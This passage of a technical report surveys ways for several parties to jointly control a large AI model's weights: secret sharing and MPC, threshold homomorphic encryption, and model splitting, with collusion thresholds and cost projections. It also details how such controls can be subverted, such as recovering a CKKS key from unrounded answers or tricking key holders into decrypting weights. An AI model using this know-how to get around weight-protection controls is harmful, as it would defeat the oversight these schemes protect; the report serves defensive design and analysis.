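| 11 holders, Shamir shares of degree 5 | All 11 | Any six |
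| 21 holders, Shamir shares of degree 10 | All 21 | Any 11 |

With replicated sharing, any two of the three holders have all three pieces of every weight between them. If one holder refuses to take part, the other two can rebuild the model and carry on, so a refusal stops the model only if they choose not to.

Multiplication creates the same gap in Shamir's scheme. If the weight and the activation are each hidden in a parabola, multiplying a holder's two shares gives a point on the product of the parabolas, a curve of degree four. Determining that curve takes five points, but finding the weight takes only three. The holders can narrow the gap by preparing triples together in advance. Any three of the five can then run the model, since opening a masked number takes only three points. This keeps the model available when a holder goes offline, but no single holder can stop the model from running.

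Additive sharing among five holders has no such gap, and four colluding holders learn nothing. But losing one share destroys the model unless someone has kept a backup.

Most MPC systems for neural networks support at most four parties. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for larger groups, based on "packed" Shamir sharing, in which one curve hides several values at once. Packing reduces communication but lowers the number of colluding holders the scheme can tolerate. With 11 holders and three values per curve, any three holders learn nothing, four or five can learn partial information, and any six can rebuild everything. With 21 holders, any eight learn nothing. The protocol handles image-recognition networks, not transformers, and it assumes the holders follow the rules.

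None of these schemes can detect collusion. Two holders in a replicated scheme can copy their pieces onto one disk and still take part in the protocol as normal.

### Holders who break the rules

A proof of semi-honest security covers a holder who follows the protocol but studies every message for clues. Malicious security also covers a holder who sends false numbers. Assuming that everyone follows the protocol may be reasonable for a company and a customer with a contract. It is much less reasonable for holders who were chosen because they don't trust each other, since at least one of them might want the model badly enough to cheat.

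In a semi-honest protocol, a holder can add 1 to its share of a result and change the result by 1 without anyone noticing. To prevent this, many malicious-secure protocols give every shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that is also split among the holders. If the key is 30, the product 15 has the tag 450, or 62 modulo 97. A holder who changes 15 to 16 must also add 30 to the tag, but doesn't know the key. With numbers this small, a guess would succeed about once in 97 attempts, so real systems use a far larger range.

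*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is a three-party system that tolerates one malicious holder. Each holder prepares keys for the other two, who check that the keys are correct before using them. Each pair then computes part of every comparison, and the group checks the combined result with a tag. If a check fails, everyone stops. Even with these checks, a comparison takes a fixed 18 rounds. A cheating holder can still halt the model, but joint control allows that anyway. Malicious security doesn't raise the collusion limit, so any two of the three holders can still rebuild the weights.

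Of the 15 transformer systems that Cheng and colleagues compare, only Mosformer and the earlier Privformer offer malicious security, and Privformer supports only the original transformer design with a simplified softmax. The paper's description of malicious security between two parties as an open problem for transformers is out of date. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) presented a two-party method the same year, and *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT and BERT models with a version up to 2.7 times as fast. BERT is a language model from 2018, tiny by current standards.

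### Who has the weights in published systems

A system can use MPC throughout and still leave one party free to run the model alone. In *Nimbus* (2024), for example, a client holds the input and a server holds the model. Neither can read what the other holds, but the server can run the model in plaintext without anyone's permission. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default.

| System | Parties that compute | Who has the weights | Security |
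|---|---|---|---|
| *Nimbus* | Client and server | The server | Semi-honest |
| Sigma, by Gupta and colleagues | Two parties, with a dealer | One of the two | Semi-honest |
| FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues | Two servers, with a dealer | Public by default | Semi-honest |
| SecureRouter, by Zhang and colleagues | Two servers | Shared between the two | Semi-honest |
| PUMA, by Dong and colleagues | Three parties | Shared among the three | Semi-honest |
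| Mosformer, by Cheng and colleagues | Three parties | Shared among the three | Malicious, one cheat |

SecureRouter, PUMA and Mosformer come closest to joint control. In all three, a model owner splits the weights and sends the shares to the computing parties. The owner can also be one of those parties, and the protocols don't require it to delete the original weights. Systems that don't split the weights can still serve as components. Ma and colleagues note that FuseFSS works with secret-shared matrix products as well as public ones, so a group could combine FuseFSS's handling of GELU and softmax with weights that nobody can read.

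MPC is also hard to scale to large models. PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under MPC, and it took several minutes to generate each token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for commercial AI services, found that most evaluations of cryptographic inference still test only models up to the size of BERT.

Ma and colleagues suggest access controls, usage limits and output checks where hidden prompts make misuse harder to spot. The holders could also require each prompt in plaintext, because MPC can hide the weights whether or not the prompt is secret. They would still have to keep the activations split among themselves, because anyone who saw a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix's outputs for 4,096 known, linearly independent inputs could recover the matrix by solving linear equations.

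## Running a model on encrypted weights: homomorphic encryption with a shared key

With homomorphic encryption (HE), one machine runs the model on encrypted weights, and the holders of the shared key only decrypt its answers. Martic and colleagues described this arrangement in 2018. It gives the holders limited control over the model, because they can't tell from a ciphertext what they are decrypting.

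### An encrypted dot product

Most modern HE schemes hide a number behind a large random-looking value and a little noise. Suppose the secret key is a number s, and all arithmetic is modulo 100,000, so only the last five digits count. To encrypt a weight w, the developer picks a random number a and a small error e, and publishes the pair (a, b), where

b = a·s + 100w + e

Someone with the key computes b − a·s, which equals 100w + e, and rounds to the nearest hundred to remove the error. Without the error, anyone who knew one weight could solve the equation for s. Adding it makes finding s a version of the "learning with errors" problem. A real key has thousands of numbers instead of one, and at that size no known classical or quantum algorithm solves the problem efficiently.

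Let s be 321 and the weights 5 and 2, with errors of 2 and −1. Their ciphertexts might be (41,207, 27,949) and (68,530, 98,329). A machine without the key can multiply these weights by activations of 3 and 4 and add the products:

a = 3 × 41,207 + 4 × 68,530 = 97,741 (modulo 100,000)

b = 3 × 27,949 + 4 × 98,329 = 77,163 (modulo 100,000)

Decrypting this pair gives 77,163 − 97,741 × 321, which is 2,302 modulo 100,000. Rounded to the nearest hundred and divided by 100, that is 23, the correct dot product. In symbols, the result is

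b − a·s = 100(3w₁ + 4w₂) + 3e₁ + 4e₂

The errors grow along with the weights. If their total reached 50, rounding could give the wrong answer.

### Multiplying ciphertexts, and bootstrapping

The activations in this example were in plaintext, which is possible only at the start of the model, and only if the machine can read the prompt. The first layer's outputs depend on the secret weights, so they stay encrypted, and from then on the machine has to multiply ciphertexts by each other. If (a, b) encrypts a weight w and (a′, b′) encrypts an activation x, the product of the two decryption formulas is

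(b − a·s)(b′ − a′·s) = bb′ − (ab′ + a′b)s + aa′s²

The machine can compute all three coefficients without knowing s. To remove the s² term and return to an ordinary pair, it uses a public "evaluation key", which contains an encryption of s². The result encodes 10,000wx, so the machine divides it by 100 to return to the original scale. This step, called rescaling, also divides the modulus by 100 and uses up one "level". The example's modulus would fall from 100,000 to 1,000 after one multiplication and to 10 after two, so real schemes start with a modulus hundreds of bits long.

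A deep network runs out of levels long before it finishes. Bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009, solves this by running the decryption steps on encrypted numbers, using an encryption of the secret key. The result is a fresh ciphertext of the same value. Publishing a key encrypted under itself requires an extra assumption, circular security, which cryptographers have not derived from standard assumptions.

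Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, called bootstrapping the main bottleneck for general computation on encrypted data. Bootstrapping has since become much faster. Stehlé (2026), in *Threshold-FHE from CKKS*, reports a version that restores 15 levels for 65,536 numbers at once in about ten milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

### CKKS and approximate answers

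Language models usually run under CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Exact schemes need a wide gap between the message and the noise so that rounding always recovers the message. CKKS skips the final rounding and treats the noise like the small errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the example's answer would be 23.02 instead of 23. Neural networks tolerate such errors well, and the noise grows more slowly than in exact schemes, so the machine can do more computation between bootstraps.

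CKKS also packs many numbers into one ciphertext, up to 65,536 in Stehlé's setup, and adds or multiplies them all in one operation. The machine sums the products in a dot product by rotating the packed numbers past one another. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that any algorithm built from additions, multiplications and rotations can run on encrypted numbers. Functions such as softmax and GELU have to be replaced by polynomials, much as in MPC.

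### Which language models have encrypted weights

Recent encrypted language models protect the customer's prompt from the server, but the server keeps readable weights. In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering*, the server computes with its own plaintext weights. THEMIS, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), also encodes the weights as plaintext. It runs all 32 layers of an 8-billion-weight model on an encrypted 128-token prompt, using a single data-centre chip. As in Nimbus, the server's owner can therefore run the model alone.

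Encrypting the weights also changes the arithmetic. CKKS has separate operations for multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext and by another ciphertext, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) explains. A server with readable weights can use the first operation, which needs no evaluation key, for every weight matrix. When the weights are encrypted, nearly all of those products need the second operation, which takes more computation.

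Stehlé describes the closest large example with both sides encrypted, a system for recognising irises. It compares 992 encrypted queries with an encrypted database of about 115,000 irises, each a list of 16,384 bits. The system treats the database as an encrypted matrix with 1.9 billion entries and multiplies it by each query. The matrix is comparable in size to a small language model, but the computation is only one matrix product and one comparison, whereas a language model needs hundreds of matrix products with softmax, GELU and normalisation between them.

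### Sharing the key

*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) showed how a group can create an HE key pair whose secret key no member knows. All the holders start from the same public random value a. Each picks a secret sᵢ and publishes a·sᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a small error. With three holders, the published values add up to a·s plus a small error, which serves as a public key for s = s₁ + s₂ + s₃. The evaluation key takes a second round because it depends on s², which contains cross terms such as s₁s₂ that no holder can compute alone. In that round, each holder multiplies its own secret into encrypted values that the others have published.

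The developer then encrypts the weights under the joint public key and gives the ciphertexts to an operator, who runs the model. To read an answer, the holders each compute a partial decryption. Suppose their secrets are 100, 150 and 71, which add up to 321, and the encrypted answer is the pair (97,741, 77,163) from before. Each holder multiplies 97,741 by its secret and adds some noise, here 6, −5 and 4. Keeping only the last five digits, the results are 74,106, 61,145 and 39,615, and their total is 74,866. Subtracting this from 77,163 leaves 2,297, so the answer is 22.97. Without the noise, anyone could divide a holder's result by 97,741 and learn the holder's secret.

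For CKKS, adding up the holders' secrets produces a poor key, because efficient computation needs a secret made mostly of zeros. Stehlé describes a method in which the holders create a temporary key, use it to generate a better key under encryption, and then jointly decrypt the result. For 32 holders, this takes four rounds of messages and doesn't require a trusted dealer.

This basic scheme needs every holder to take part. Shamir sharing allows a smaller quorum, but its multipliers also multiply the noise. In the 3-of-5 example with arithmetic modulo 97, the first three holders used 3, −3 and 1, which are small enough to be harmless. If the fourth holder replaces the third, one of the multipliers becomes 1/3, which is 65 modulo 97. An error of 1 then becomes an error of 65. With the moduli used in real schemes, the error grows far more.

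One solution is for the holders to agree in advance who will take part, so that each can apply its multiplier before adding noise. Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé (2026), in *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors*, found efficient attacks that recover the key in the main schemes of this type, and proposed a repair that masks each partial decryption with pseudorandom values. Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Tulva*, let holders respond at different times without knowing who else will take part, and tested groups of up to 512. But their method does not work with CKKS, though it works with almost every other practical HE scheme, and it relies on a trusted dealer, who could decrypt the weights alone. A group that wanted to share a language model today would have to build on the repair published in January 2026, which is very recent by cryptographers'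 standards.

### How control differs from MPC

HE requires far fewer messages than MPC, but the operator does far more arithmetic. In Stehlé's comparison for iris recognition, the HE version needs three rounds of communication and the MPC version needs dozens. The gap should be wider for a language model, because MPC takes many rounds for each layer and each word. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead of a multiplication at more than 1,000 times for HE and more than 24 times for MPC.

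The encrypted computation involves no secrets, so the operator can spread it over any available machines, including unguarded ones. Adding key holders doesn't slow it down. But the holders lose the ability to stop the model mid-sentence. The operator can generate pages of encrypted text without asking anyone, and the holders can only decide whether to decrypt it.

Any quorum that can decrypt an answer can also decrypt the weights, so a group can't set a higher threshold for the weights than for answers. With a 5-of-9 threshold, for example, any five key holders can decrypt both the answers and the whole model, while four can decrypt neither.

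### Answers that give away the key

Li and Micciancio showed that an ordinary CKKS answer can reveal the secret key to someone who only watches. In the example, the operator has the pair (97,741, 77,163). If it also sees the unrounded result, 2,302, it can subtract that from 77,163 to learn that 97,741 × s is 74,861 modulo 100,000, then divide to get s = 321. An exact scheme would round the result to 2,300, and the same steps would give the wrong key, 92,043. With numbers this small, the operator could still find the key by trying a few values near 2,300, but a real ciphertext has thousands of separate errors to guess.

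They tested the attack on four major open-source libraries, using common calculations such as a variance and a logistic function. In most settings it recovered the key in all 100 runs, and each run took between a few seconds and a minute. CKKS satisfied the standard definition of security, but that definition assumes an attacker never sees a decrypted result. In a shared model the operator has every ciphertext and its customers expect to read the answers, so the first answer could be enough to expose all the weights.

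The usual defence is "noise flooding", which adds enough fresh noise to an answer to drown out the original errors. Holders in a threshold scheme already add noise to protect their shares. According to estimates cited in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), protecting the shares takes more noise than blocking Li and Micciancio's attack, so the same noise can do both. Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues (*High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption*, 2025) avoid flooding by having the holders round the answer in a joint computation, which requires them all to be online at the same time.

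Flooding requires the encrypted answer to be extremely precise because the added noise is so large. Stehlé gives 2⁶⁴ or more as a possible size for the noise at the usual 128-bit security level. For yes-or-no outputs, the machine can compute at low precision and sharpen the result at the end by repeatedly applying 3x² − 2x³, which turns 0.1 into 0.028 and then 0.002, and moves values near 1 closer to 1. This method should suit language models, since 17 yes-or-no bits are enough to identify one of 130,000 tokens.

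The noise must also grow with the number of decryptions. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives two analyses of how fast. In the simpler one, the width of the noise grows in proportion to the number of decryptions, and in the tighter one it grows only with the square root. For a billion decryptions, the first means losing about 30 bits of precision and the second about 15.

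*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) points out a further weakness in the defence. Later researchers got round it when someone chose the noise for one calculation and then ran a different one, which a dishonest operator would have good reason to do.

### When the "answer" is the weights

An operator who wants the weights can submit their ciphertexts to the key holders for decryption. The key holders can't tell these from ciphertexts of answers, because both are pairs of random-looking values. They could keep a list of the original weight ciphertexts and refuse to decrypt those, but the operator can add an encryption of zero to any of them. This produces a new ciphertext that isn't on the list but decrypts to the same weights.

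Extracting a trillion weights this way would take about 15 million decryptions, at 65,536 weights each, and a strict limit on requests might prevent that. But the operator could need far fewer requests, because the evaluation key contains an encryption of s², and anyone who gets that decrypted can work out s. One or a few such requests, hidden among millions of genuine ones, could be enough to decrypt the whole model. *SoK*, a survey of HE's resistance to attackers who can have ciphertexts decrypted, describes the same danger for bootstrapping keys.

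The holders need to know where a ciphertext came from before they decrypt it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024) formalizes this by requiring that a computed ciphertext be linked to the original encrypted inputs. Asharov and colleagues gave two ways to establish this link. Either every party repeats the computation, or the machine that did it proves that the result is correct.

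Repeating the computation is simple because it uses no secrets and always gives the same output. A holder who starts from the agreed weight ciphertexts, program and prompt should get exactly the operator's result. Zama, a company that uses HE to keep blockchain transactions confidential, already uses a similar system. It splits the decryption key among a group of nodes and gives nine out of 13 as an example threshold. According to Zama's *Coprocessor* documentation, the operators that do the encrypted arithmetic publish fingerprints of their results so that outsiders can check them, and access lists record what the nodes may decrypt.

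Checking a payment takes little computation, but checking a language model's output means running the model again under encryption. If five holders each did this, the total computation would rise sixfold, and each holder would need as much hardware as the operator. Random spot checks are unsafe because a single unchecked request can expose the key. Leaving the checks to others is also unsafe, because a holder that does so in effect gives them its vote.

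A proof of correct evaluation would let the holders check the operator's computation quickly without repeating it, but this is still mostly a research goal. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) found attacks on earlier attempts to guarantee correct results. CKKS is especially difficult because rescaling rounds numbers, and the operator has to prove that every rounding error is within its permitted range. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) removed an overhead in these range proofs that grew in proportion to ciphertext size. Verification is only useful if it is faster than redoing the computation, which *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described as a challenge.

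Even with a perfect check, the holders learn only that the ciphertext came from the agreed program, weights and prompt. To judge how the model is being used, they would have to require readable prompts, as with MPC, or decrypt and read each answer before passing it on.

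## What computing on protected weights costs at the scale of the largest models

Nobody has run a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones on protected weights, so all figures for that scale are estimates. The most thorough come from *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). The paper audits 62 systems, nearly all of which run transformers under MPC, HE or a mix of the two. It projects that a model with 405 billion weights would take between six minutes and 23 hours to produce one token. In plaintext, a model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token.

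### What the audit compared

Published speeds are hard to compare because each paper measures something different. One gives the time for a single prompt, another gives the average over a batch, and some leave out preparation that takes longer than the run. Das and colleagues recorded the conditions behind the main result in each of the 62 papers, which date from 2022 to July 2026. They compared all 1,891 possible pairs of systems on eight points: what each system protects, whom it protects against, the type of model, how far the system alters the model, which phases of the work the measurement covers, whether the measurement is an average over a batch, the network, and whether the paper reports enough to tell.

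Of the 395 pairs that ran the same kind of model, 277 also altered the model to a similar degree, and 58 of those also matched on the threat, the protected assets and the cost accounting. Only one pair, the HE systems NEXUS and Euston, matched on all eight criteria, because one deliberately reimplemented the other. Even these two papers differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

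Das and colleagues made these entries by hand. They checked them by having a language model read every paper without seeing the entries, and corrected 40 of 992 after looking into the disagreements. Missing information explains little of the result, because assuming that every unreported item matches raises the number of comparable pairs only to 93. A paper's claim to be twice as fast as an earlier system is therefore weak evidence that a group of holders would gain by switching. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside simpler functions, different hardware or a narrower definition of cost.

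The largest protected model grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023, with PUMA, and 13 billion in 2024, when Sigma ran Llama2-13B. It has not grown since. Comparable models in papers from 2025 and 2026 have 7 or 8 billion weights, while public models have passed a trillion. The increase from 7 to 13 billion also overstates the progress, because Sigma's timing leaves out preparation while PUMA's covers the whole run.

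### The projected cost of one token

Das and colleagues projected costs for Sigma, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS, one system of each main type. Sigma and PUMA are the MPC systems described earlier. BumbleBee is a two-party system that uses HE for matrix products and MPC for the rest. NEXUS runs the whole model under HE, with no messages during the computation.

| System and quantity | 7–13 billion weights (from published results) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
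|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, time without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Sigma, traffic | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| Sigma, keys from the dealer | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA, time | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| PUMA, traffic | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee, time | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| BumbleBee, traffic | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
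| NEXUS, average time in a batch of 32 | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS, time for one query alone | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Sigma and NEXUS ran on GPUs, while PUMA and BumbleBee ran on CPUs. The hardware may explain much of the difference in their results, so the table doesn't rank the systems.

The 44 minutes for NEXUS is also misleading as a measure of how long a user waits. It is the average time per query in a batch of 32, and the whole batch takes about 23 hours, the same as one query alone. Batching gives the operator one token for each of the 32 queries in that time, but no user gets a token sooner.

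### How far to trust the projections

Gupta and colleagues, who developed Sigma, reported its running time, network traffic and key size for models of several sizes, from 0.124 to 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues fitted a power law to each measure, making it proportional to Pᵝ, where P is the number of weights. For key size, β is 0.72, so doubling the model multiplies key size by about 1.65. To test the fit, Das and colleagues fitted the curves to only the smaller models and predicted the figures for the 13-billion-weight model. The predictions were within 7.7% for time, 2.5% for traffic and 5.3% for key size.

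Projecting to 405 billion weights is much harder because that is 31 times the size of the largest model measured. The time may also rise more steeply than the projection assumes. Between Sigma's two largest models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, it rose from 23.1 to 37.6 seconds, an exponent of 0.79, while the projected 384 seconds implies about 0.68. At the steeper rate, a model with 405 billion weights would take about 560 seconds and need about 6.6 terabytes of keys.

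The other three systems had results at only one large size, so Das and colleagues had to assume a scaling exponent. PUMA's estimated time is 2.6 hours, but it ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 hours as the exponent varies between 0.8 and 1.2. The table's figure of 119 gigabytes for PUMA's traffic may be too high. It assumes that traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, but Das and colleagues say such traffic grows with the square root, and the table follows that rule for BumbleBee. Under the square-root rule, PUMA's traffic would be about 16 gigabytes.

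They also warn that no curve can predict a sudden change, such as running out of memory. Gupta and colleagues came across one with CrypTen, the older MPC framework, which took 108 seconds on a model with 1.3 billion weights and ran out of graphics memory at 7 billion. Sigma's keys for one pass through a model with 405 billion weights would take up nearly five times the memory of each machine in its tests.

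The length of the text probably matters more than any of this. PUMA's figure comes from an eight-token prompt. Dong and colleagues measured 0.9 gigabytes of traffic for a four-token prompt and 1.8 gigabytes for an eight-token one. Generating a second output token added another 2.1 gigabytes, about what a fresh pass over nine tokens would take. A prompt of several hundred tokens would presumably require far more traffic. Sigma's figure is for a 128-token prompt. When Gupta and colleagues lengthened the prompt to 1,024 tokens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the time rose 14-fold.

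Ordinary chatbots store the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so they only have to process the new token at each step. Sigma's 128-token pass through the 13-billion-weight model computes 71 million activation functions, but a single token needs only about 553,000. Das and colleagues mention two 2026 systems that store these intermediate results in protected form. If this worked for a model with 405 billion weights, each token after the first could take much less work than the table suggests.

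### A 500-token answer

Suppose the holders ask a 405-billion-weight model a question, and the answer is 500 tokens long, a little under a page. If every token costs the same, Sigma's projection gives

500 × 384 seconds = 192,000 seconds

or about 53 hours. PUMA's 2.6 hours per token comes to 54 days, and BumbleBee's 13 hours to about nine months. NEXUS would take about 16 months, for one answer or for 32. These are calculations from projections, not measurements.

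Sigma's 53-hour figure also excludes the dealer's keys. If each pass needs its own keys, generating the answer uses up about 2.5 petabytes of them. Das and colleagues at one point describe the keys as a one-time set-up, but they count them per query in their table. The masks inside the keys are safe to use only once.

### Preparation, bandwidth and batching

Das and colleagues attribute the lack of growth since 2024 to three limits that better protocols alone will not remove.

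Preparation can take much longer than running the model. For Sigma's 13-billion-weight model, the dealer took 41 seconds to generate the keys and 357 seconds to send them over a fast local network, and the two holders then ran the model in 38 seconds. At 405 billion weights, sending the keys over the same network would take about 70 minutes for one token and 24 days for the 500-token answer. The dealer could send them in advance, but then each holder would have to store an enormous quantity of keys and keep them secret. On BERT-large, which has about a third of a billion weights, Ma and colleagues used FuseFSS to cut the keys from 48.8 to 37.1 gigabytes and the running time from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds. The same proportional saving on the 500-token answer would still leave about 1.9 petabytes of keys.

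Bandwidth sets a minimum time per token, however fast the chips are. For a model with 70 billion weights, the interactive systems exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second link. This is the easiest limit to overcome with money, since a 20-gigabit-per-second link would carry 58 gigabytes in 23 seconds.

Homomorphic encryption's better performance figures depend on batching, which spreads the computation over many queries. A popular chatbot always has enough queries waiting to fill a batch of 32, but a model that several parties keep encrypted because it is dangerous might get only a few queries a week. Each of those queries would require the full computation, with no others to share it.

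### Holders who are far apart

The machines in these tests were mostly close together. A network round trip took 0.1 milliseconds in PUMA's tests and 0.05 milliseconds in Sigma's. Holders who are meant to be independent should be in different organisations and preferably in different countries, and a round trip between countries takes hundreds of times as long.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Sigma over a slower link, with 305 megabits per second and a round trip of 60 milliseconds. The 13-billion-weight model took 8.3 minutes instead of 38 seconds. BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million weights, took about 7 seconds instead of 0.09. Sending its 20 megabytes of traffic over such a link would take half a second, so nearly all the extra time must have been spent waiting for messages.

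This waiting grows with the number of layers. To find the largest of 128 scores in softmax, Sigma's holders need 14 rounds of messages. If each round takes 30 milliseconds, half the round trip, and the model has 100 layers, this step alone adds 42 seconds per token, or nearly six hours to a 500-token answer. Faster chips wouldn't shorten this delay, and the speed of light limits how much a better cable could. Sending the keys would take even longer. At 305 megabits per second, the 4.9 terabytes of keys for each token would take 36 hours to send, and the keys for the whole answer would take about two years, so it would be quicker to send them on disks by lorry.

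The holders could put their machines in one building, each in its own locked cage. That would restore the speed of a local network, but whoever controls the building, or the country it stands in, would then have physical access to every share. With HE, the key holders exchange messages only to decrypt the answers, so the system loses little speed when they are on different continents. For a single query, however, HE is the slowest of the four.

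There is even less evidence for larger groups. Nobody seems to have published traffic or running times for 11 or 21 holders running a language model of any useful size. The packed scheme by Zhang and colleagues cut total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 and running time by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with an earlier many-party protocol, but those tests used image-recognition networks. The earlier protocol ran out of memory on one of them, VGG16.

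### When no party has the weights

Of the 62 systems in the audit, 49 protect both the user's input and the model, though most hide the weights only from the customer. PUMA is the only one of the four systems in the cost table that splits the weights, so the figures for the other three need adjusting before they apply to joint control.

If two holders each had a share of the weights, Sigma's running cost would probably change little, because its two parties already compute with masked weights. The holders would have to open those masked weights together only once, each sending about 3.2 terabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model.

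BumbleBee would slow down more. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecMoE* that earlier two-party systems of this kind multiply encrypted activations by weights that the server has in plaintext. If two holders each had only a share of the weights, each would have to do this multiplication with its own share, so the HE work would at least double. NEXUS would also slow down if the weights were encrypted, but the audit has no figure for how much.

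Splitting the weights also takes a lot of memory. Each of PUMA's holders stores two 8-byte pieces of every weight, which would come to 6.5 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. Each holder would need about 140 of the 46-gigabyte graphics cards that Gupta and colleagues used just to keep those pieces in graphics memory.

Protection against cheating holders may slow a system less than one would expect. Only four of the 62 systems clearly offer it. Cheng and colleagues report that one of them, Mosformer, runs about as fast as leading semi-honest systems once preparation is complete. They tested it on BERT and GPT-2, so the result may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

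### Models that use only some of their weights

Many very large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router picks a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts, to process each token. In plaintext, the experts that aren't picked take almost no computation. In a protected computation, anyone who sees which experts run learns something about the prompt. Running all of them hides the choice but loses the saving in computation.

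Shen and colleagues found a way to hide the choice and still run only one expert. The parties create an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies every expert's weights by that expert's entry and adds up the results. If three experts have the weights 5, 2 and 7 in the same position and the list is 0, 1, 0, the sum is an encrypted 2. The server gets an encrypted copy of the chosen expert and runs only that copy, and the copy doesn't reveal which expert was chosen.

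With this method, a model 63 times as large took only 15.2 times as long to run. In plaintext, however, the extra experts would have added very little time, so hiding which experts are chosen removes much of the benefit. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hides the choice by balancing the load across the experts. Its largest model has 16.4 billion weights, more than Sigma's, but Das and colleagues don't count it as a new record because it uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token.

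SecMoE's server has all the experts in plaintext, so the system doesn't currently provide joint control. But holders who insist on reading every prompt have less reason to hide the choice of experts, and could run only the ones the router picks. Suppose a trillion-weight model uses 40 billion weights per token, and each token takes as long as it would in an ordinary 40-billion-weight model. Each token would then take about 80 seconds according to Sigma's fitted curve, or 11 hours for 500 tokens. The holders would still have to store shares of all one trillion weights. They would also see which experts the router picks for known prompts, and how much this reveals about the weights is an open question.

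Larger models can be run if only part of the model is encrypted. The FLUTE system ran a model with 70 billion weights this way, encrypting only part of the transformer. Das and colleagues leave it out of the record because its guarantee is weaker. That guarantee may be enough for a customer who wants to hide a prompt. Whether it is enough for joint control depends on who can read the unencrypted part and how hard it would be for them to rebuild the rest. The same problem arises when holders divide a model into readable parts.

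### Earlier estimates of the overhead

Older estimates of the slowdown look far more encouraging than the 2026 audit's factor of 1,000 to 100,000 at 70 billion weights. In 2018, Martic and colleagues gave factors starting at 24 for MPC and 1,000 for HE. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared 27 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights under Sigma with 0.37 seconds in plaintext, a factor of 73.

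Protected inference hasn't become slower. Sigma was 12 to 19 times as fast as CrypTen when it came out. The 2018 figures covered only single multiplications, not softmax or the other functions that take up most of the time. The 2024 comparison left out preparation, and including the time to generate and send the keys raises the slowdown factor from 73 to about 700. The plaintext run in that comparison was also slow, judging by the audit's assumption of only tens of milliseconds per token for a model ten times as large.

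### Uses that could bear the delay

Computing on protected weights at this size is too slow for chatbots, coding assistants and other interactive uses. It is even less practical for models that reason at length before they answer, since 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 44 days at Sigma's projected rate. Enclaves add far less overhead and are the more realistic choice for everyday use.

Computing on protected weights at this scale is best suited to important questions with very short answers. An international panel might ask a jointly held model for a yes or no on whether a piece of software matches what a country has declared. Under Sigma's projection, this would take about six minutes if the keys were already in place and the material fitted into 128 tokens. A real program would take much longer. The holders could also test a sealed model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions of similar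 length in about four and a half days, plus about seven weeks to send the keys.

Small models are more practical. A model with 7 billion weights takes 23 seconds per pass under Sigma, not counting the keys, which could be acceptable for a filter that screens a few important requests a day. The large model behind the filter would need another form of protection.

*From Models to Services* points out that all of these methods need the provider to run the protocol. A developer would therefore have to accept the delay on its own product. The holders would also be tempted to avoid the delay, because any two of PUMA's three holders could rebuild the weights and, with suitable hardware, probably produce in about a minute the answer that would take 54 days under the protocol.

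## Dividing the model into parts held by different parties

Of the ways to make every run depend on several parties, the model splitting that Martic and colleagues proposed in 2018 adds the least computation. Each party runs its own layers in plaintext, at ordinary speed, and sends the resulting activations to the next party.

The parties have to exchange very little data. In Llama-2-7B, the activations for one token are 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, whereas PUMA's parties exchange about 2.1 gigabytes to produce one token. If five parties are 30 milliseconds apart, sending the activations around all five in a loop adds 150 milliseconds per token. Petals, a system in which participants each run a few layers over the internet, has reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models*. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes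 83 seconds, compared with 16 hours under Sigma's projection for a model of the same size.

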